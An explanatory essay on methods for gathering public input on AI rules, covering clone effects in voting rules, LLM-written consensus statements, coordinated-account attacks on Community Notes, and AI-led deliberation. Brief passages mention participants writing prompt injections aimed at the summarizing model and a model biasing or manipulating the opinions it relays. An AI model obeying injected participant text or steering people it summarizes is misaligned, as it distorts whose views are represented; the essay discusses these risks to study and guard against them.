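A list ranked by approval can fill up with versions of the same idea. In the invented example, the top four statements are U ("say how sure it is") with 85 approvals, P ("answer directly and cite sources") with 63, S with 62 and R ("decline and refer to a doctor") with 27. If two more people write paraphrases of P and the same 63 people approve both, the top four become U and three versions of P. The list then loses S, which has one approval fewer than P, and R, which represents the other side of the main dispute.

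Copies have the opposite effect when people vote only for their favorite. P is the favorite of 60 people and R of 27. If P's supporters divide equally among three versions of P, each version gets 20 votes and R wins with 27.

Some voting rules for ranked ballots avoid both problems when the copies are perfect clones, meaning that every voter ranks them next to each other. Under instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Schulze rule, removing one clone doesn't change the result, except that the other clone may win in its place. Real paraphrases are rarely perfect clones because someone usually ranks another option between them. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) examines whether the protection extends to these imperfect clones.

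In theory, protection against clones doesn't extend to near-clones. Suppose 50 people rank three statements in the order X, Y, Z, another 50 rank them Z, Y, X, and one person ranks them X, Z, Y. Everyone ranks Y and Z together, and all but one person rank X and Y together. If X wins, removing it should make its near-clone Y the winner, but Z beats Y by 51 to 50. The same problem arises if Y or Z wins. No rule that follows the majority when two options remain can pass this test. With four or more options, the three clone-proof rules also fail a weaker test, which requires only that the organizer can safely remove at least one of the two near-clones.

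The results are better in practice. Delemazure examined 2,581 sets of rankings from the Habermas Machine experiments, each with five people and four model-written statements. Perfect clones appeared in 36.5% of these sets, compared with 17.3% of sets of random rankings. The table shows how often removing a clone left the result effectively unchanged. Near-clones here are pairs that four of the five people ranked next to each other.

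| Voting rule | Perfect clones | Near-clones |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 100% | 85% |
| Ranked pairs | 100% | 83% |
| Borda count | 91% | 71% |
| Most first-place votes | 91% | 73% |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze rule, which Delemazure expects to behave much like ranked pairs. If so, removing one of two near-clones would change the result about one time in six.

Delemazure leaves approval votes to future work, so these findings don't directly cover Polis or Remesh. A proportional rule such as PAV would help there. Merging clones automatically would be risky, since people can rank two statements next to each other even if they say different things. In the example with 101 people, Y is a near-clone of both X and Z, although nearly everyone puts X and Z at opposite ends of their ranking.

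### Prompts, order and the model's leanings

When a language model writes the statements, the same prompt and opinions can by chance produce noticeably better or worse ones. Fish and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of four from their abortion survey and had GPT-4o write consensus statements for each group. They scored every statement by the model's prediction of how the least satisfied member would rate it. By this measure, a single draft beat all four members' own statements 61% of the time, and the best of four drafts did so 79% of the time.

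In early tests, GPT-4o sometimes wrote that abortion was a sensitive and controversial topic instead of taking a position. The team added a filter for such texts, but it flagged nothing in the pilot. Without a filter, an organizer could end up with a statement that nobody disagrees with because it expresses no view.

The order of the opinions in the prompt may also matter. For a UK experiment on group statements, researchers shuffled the opinions in each of 301 prompts into about 20 random orders, partly to reduce order effects. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses data from that experiment to study how robust and vulnerable model-written statements are. An organizer could generate a statement from each order and, if the statements differ in substance, let participants vote on the most different ones.

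A model's own political leanings are harder to detect. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, cite many studies that found left-wing leanings when models answer political questions. They say it is still unclear whether these leanings carry over when a model summarizes other people's opinions. GPT-5 mini's poor compromises for simulated conservatives suggest they might, but that test doesn't isolate the cause. Revel and Pénigaud propose a more direct test, in which researchers write sets of opinions with a known imbalance and check whether the summaries preserve it. The researchers could then swap the majority and minority positions. Comparing several models is less informative because they could all share a leaning.

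A small bias can grow if people keep responding to text that a model has rewritten. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models this process for an AI with a fixed bias. In a simplified version, each person's new opinion is 20% their original view and 80% the group average as the AI presents it. If the AI shifts that average by one point each time, the group has moved 0.8 points after one round, 1.44 after two and eventually 4. Most consultations have only one or two rounds, so the initial bias matters more than its growth.

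### Coordinated voting

Bridging offers some protection against fake accounts, because a crowd that votes as one camp can't create agreement across camps. But *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) showed that coordinated accounts can imitate several camps to manipulate the core algorithm behind X's Community Notes. The accounts rate other notes so that they appear to hold different viewpoints, then all support the same note. The algorithm can count this support as agreement across camps.

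The team used X's public data to simulate the attack. Of the notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings, up to 10.7% would have crossed the threshold for publication with fewer than ten coordinated ratings. No note with a score low enough to count as "not helpful" would have crossed it. An extra "not helpful" rating can also occasionally raise a note's score by changing how the model fits the other ratings.

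The simulation covers only the core algorithm. X also looks for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings, and other people may rate a note down once it becomes visible. Several members of the team work on Community Notes, and X has deployed a new safeguard based on the research. The safeguard calculates a second score from ratings that X requested from contributors and blocks a note if its two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them about. The team estimates that if X sampled 1% of contributors, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts.

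Selvam and colleagues didn't test Polis or Remesh, but part of the problem applies to them too. Polis also infers people's groups from their votes, and small groups are especially easy to influence. In the invented example, adding three accounts to C that approve of U and don't vote on S would raise U's approval there from 40% to 54% (7 out of 13). U would then overtake S on max-min agreement, where S has 50%. On Remesh, the accounts would have to claim the right demographic details instead of building a voting history.

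Remesh's random sampling helps defend against coordinated voting. With 273 answers and nine votes per person, a participant has about a 3% chance of seeing any particular answer, so 100 coordinated accounts would cast only about three votes on it. But because Remesh predicts most votes, the accounts' votes on other answers could still influence the estimated support for that one. Polis also chooses which statement a participant sees next, but someone who keeps voting can eventually reach most statements.

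A minimum level of support helps on either platform. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats who agree within their parties but not across them, except that one person from each party supports the same few statements. A bridging score would rank those statements first, although only two of the 200 people support them. Two fake accounts could produce the same result. Requiring, say, 50% agreement in every group would exclude such statements.

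### Strategic answers and the verification vote

Participants can also manipulate a proportional slate by hiding some of their preferences. P is sure to get a place on a slate of four because 60 people rate it at 6. Suppose 25 of them pretend that U is their favorite and give P a low rating. Process 1, the slate-building algorithm from Fish and colleagues, would then include P once and U once instead of P twice. The 25 lose nothing because P is still on the slate, but a developer would see only one of the four statements expressing a view that 60% of people hold.

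Other participants may write text meant to instruct the model instead of expressing an opinion. Fish and colleagues say their process still needs protection against these prompt injections and the model's biases before anyone uses it for high-stakes decisions. As a safeguard, they propose the final vote described earlier, in which organizers reject the slate if any participant's own statement reveals a violation of balanced justified representation (BJR).

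The vote can miss views that no participant wrote down, and it can also pass a slate whose last statement is bad. Consider a slate with P twice, R once and a fourth statement, such as an advertisement, that everyone rates at 1. The first three statements can represent 75 people well. The other 25 could object only if they all rated the same alternative above 1, but each of the five original statements is rejected by at least one of them, so the slate would pass.

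The vote also doesn't reveal a biased question or briefing, because either would affect the ratings of the slate and of participants' statements alike. It doesn't separate sincere objections from coordinated ones either. On a slate of four, a quarter of the voters could force a rejection by rating their own statement 6 and every statement on the slate 0. Organizers can limit these problems by recruiting a new random sample for the vote and requiring a minimum average rating for each statement among the people matched to it.

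### Whether there is a fixed opinion to measure

Polis, Remesh and generative social choice all rely on a table of real or predicted reactions. Revel and Pénigaud call this table the "will matrix" and warn that people may treat it as a record of what the public wants. They trace the matrix to a 1970s technique in which people rated 200 to 300 words and researchers reduced the ratings to a few dimensions, such as duty versus pleasure.

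Revel and Pénigaud argue that what people say they want depends on the options they see, the media and politics around them, and how the question is asked. For example, a secret ballot protects voters from pressure while a public vote makes them accountable for their choice, so the two can produce different results, and neither is obviously the public's true will. They therefore want these methods to inform public debate, not make binding decisions.

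A vote count records how people responded on a particular day, so it doesn't require fixed opinions. Predicting votes requires more, because it assigns people opinions on statements they never read. A developer who applies the results for a year also assumes that the opinions last. This is reasonable for some questions, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgments are probably stable, especially when one response is clearly better than another. They suggest checking whether people give the same answer later and under a different wording, and whether their answers predict what they do. The objection that people lack fixed opinions is strongest for unfamiliar questions, such as what an AI should remember about its users.

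In Revel and Pénigaud's alternative, which might do without the matrix, a language model would talk with each person, offer facts and opposing arguments, and then summarize everyone's considered views. Their comparison of methods lists this approach's framing as "none", which is hard to accept because a model that chooses which facts and counterarguments to offer is framing the issue, privately and differently for each person. They do warn elsewhere that the AI could manipulate people or that people could rely on it too much.

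### Testing the case for deliberation

Supporters of deliberation reply that changing people's views is part of its purpose. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites evidence that participants in structured discussions learn facts, moderate their positions and become more willing to accept outcomes they didn't initially want. On this view, an opinion formed after hearing the arguments is a better basis for a rule than a first reaction.

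But a change of mind isn't necessarily an improvement. Revel and Pénigaud note that people in long assemblies may also move closer together out of conformity. If good arguments caused the change, people should move in similar directions when the issue is presented in different but fair ways.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) partially test this in *DeliberationBench*, using results from four deliberative polls. In these polls, representative samples gave their opinions before and after reading balanced materials, discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts. One was a 2023 forum organized with Meta, in which 393 US participants considered 34 proposals about chatbots. The researchers then had 4,088 other Americans each discuss the same kinds of proposals with one of six language models. A control group talked to a model about travel.

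On the chatbot questions, 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation changed their views. Average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative poll, and the researchers found no such relationship in the control group. Two quite different processes had similar effects, which supports the reply. It doesn't prove the new opinions were better, because the polls' briefing materials and the models' training data may reflect the same experts and leave out the same arguments.

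Across all the topics, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale after the deliberative polls, but hardly changed after the conversations with models. An organizer who replaces group discussion with a chatbot briefing may therefore find less common ground, even if the average opinion ends up the same.

Deliberation also makes participants' opinions less representative of the public they came from, and most of an assistant's users will never hear the same arguments. A developer can defend a rule by saying that informed people supported it, but shouldn't claim that the general public already does.

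A stronger test would randomly assign people to one of two balanced briefings written by separate teams, then compare which rules each group supports. Recruiting for a second run of Konya and colleagues' process would cost about $10,000. If a rule passed in one group and failed in the other, the developer would know that support for it depended on who wrote the briefing.
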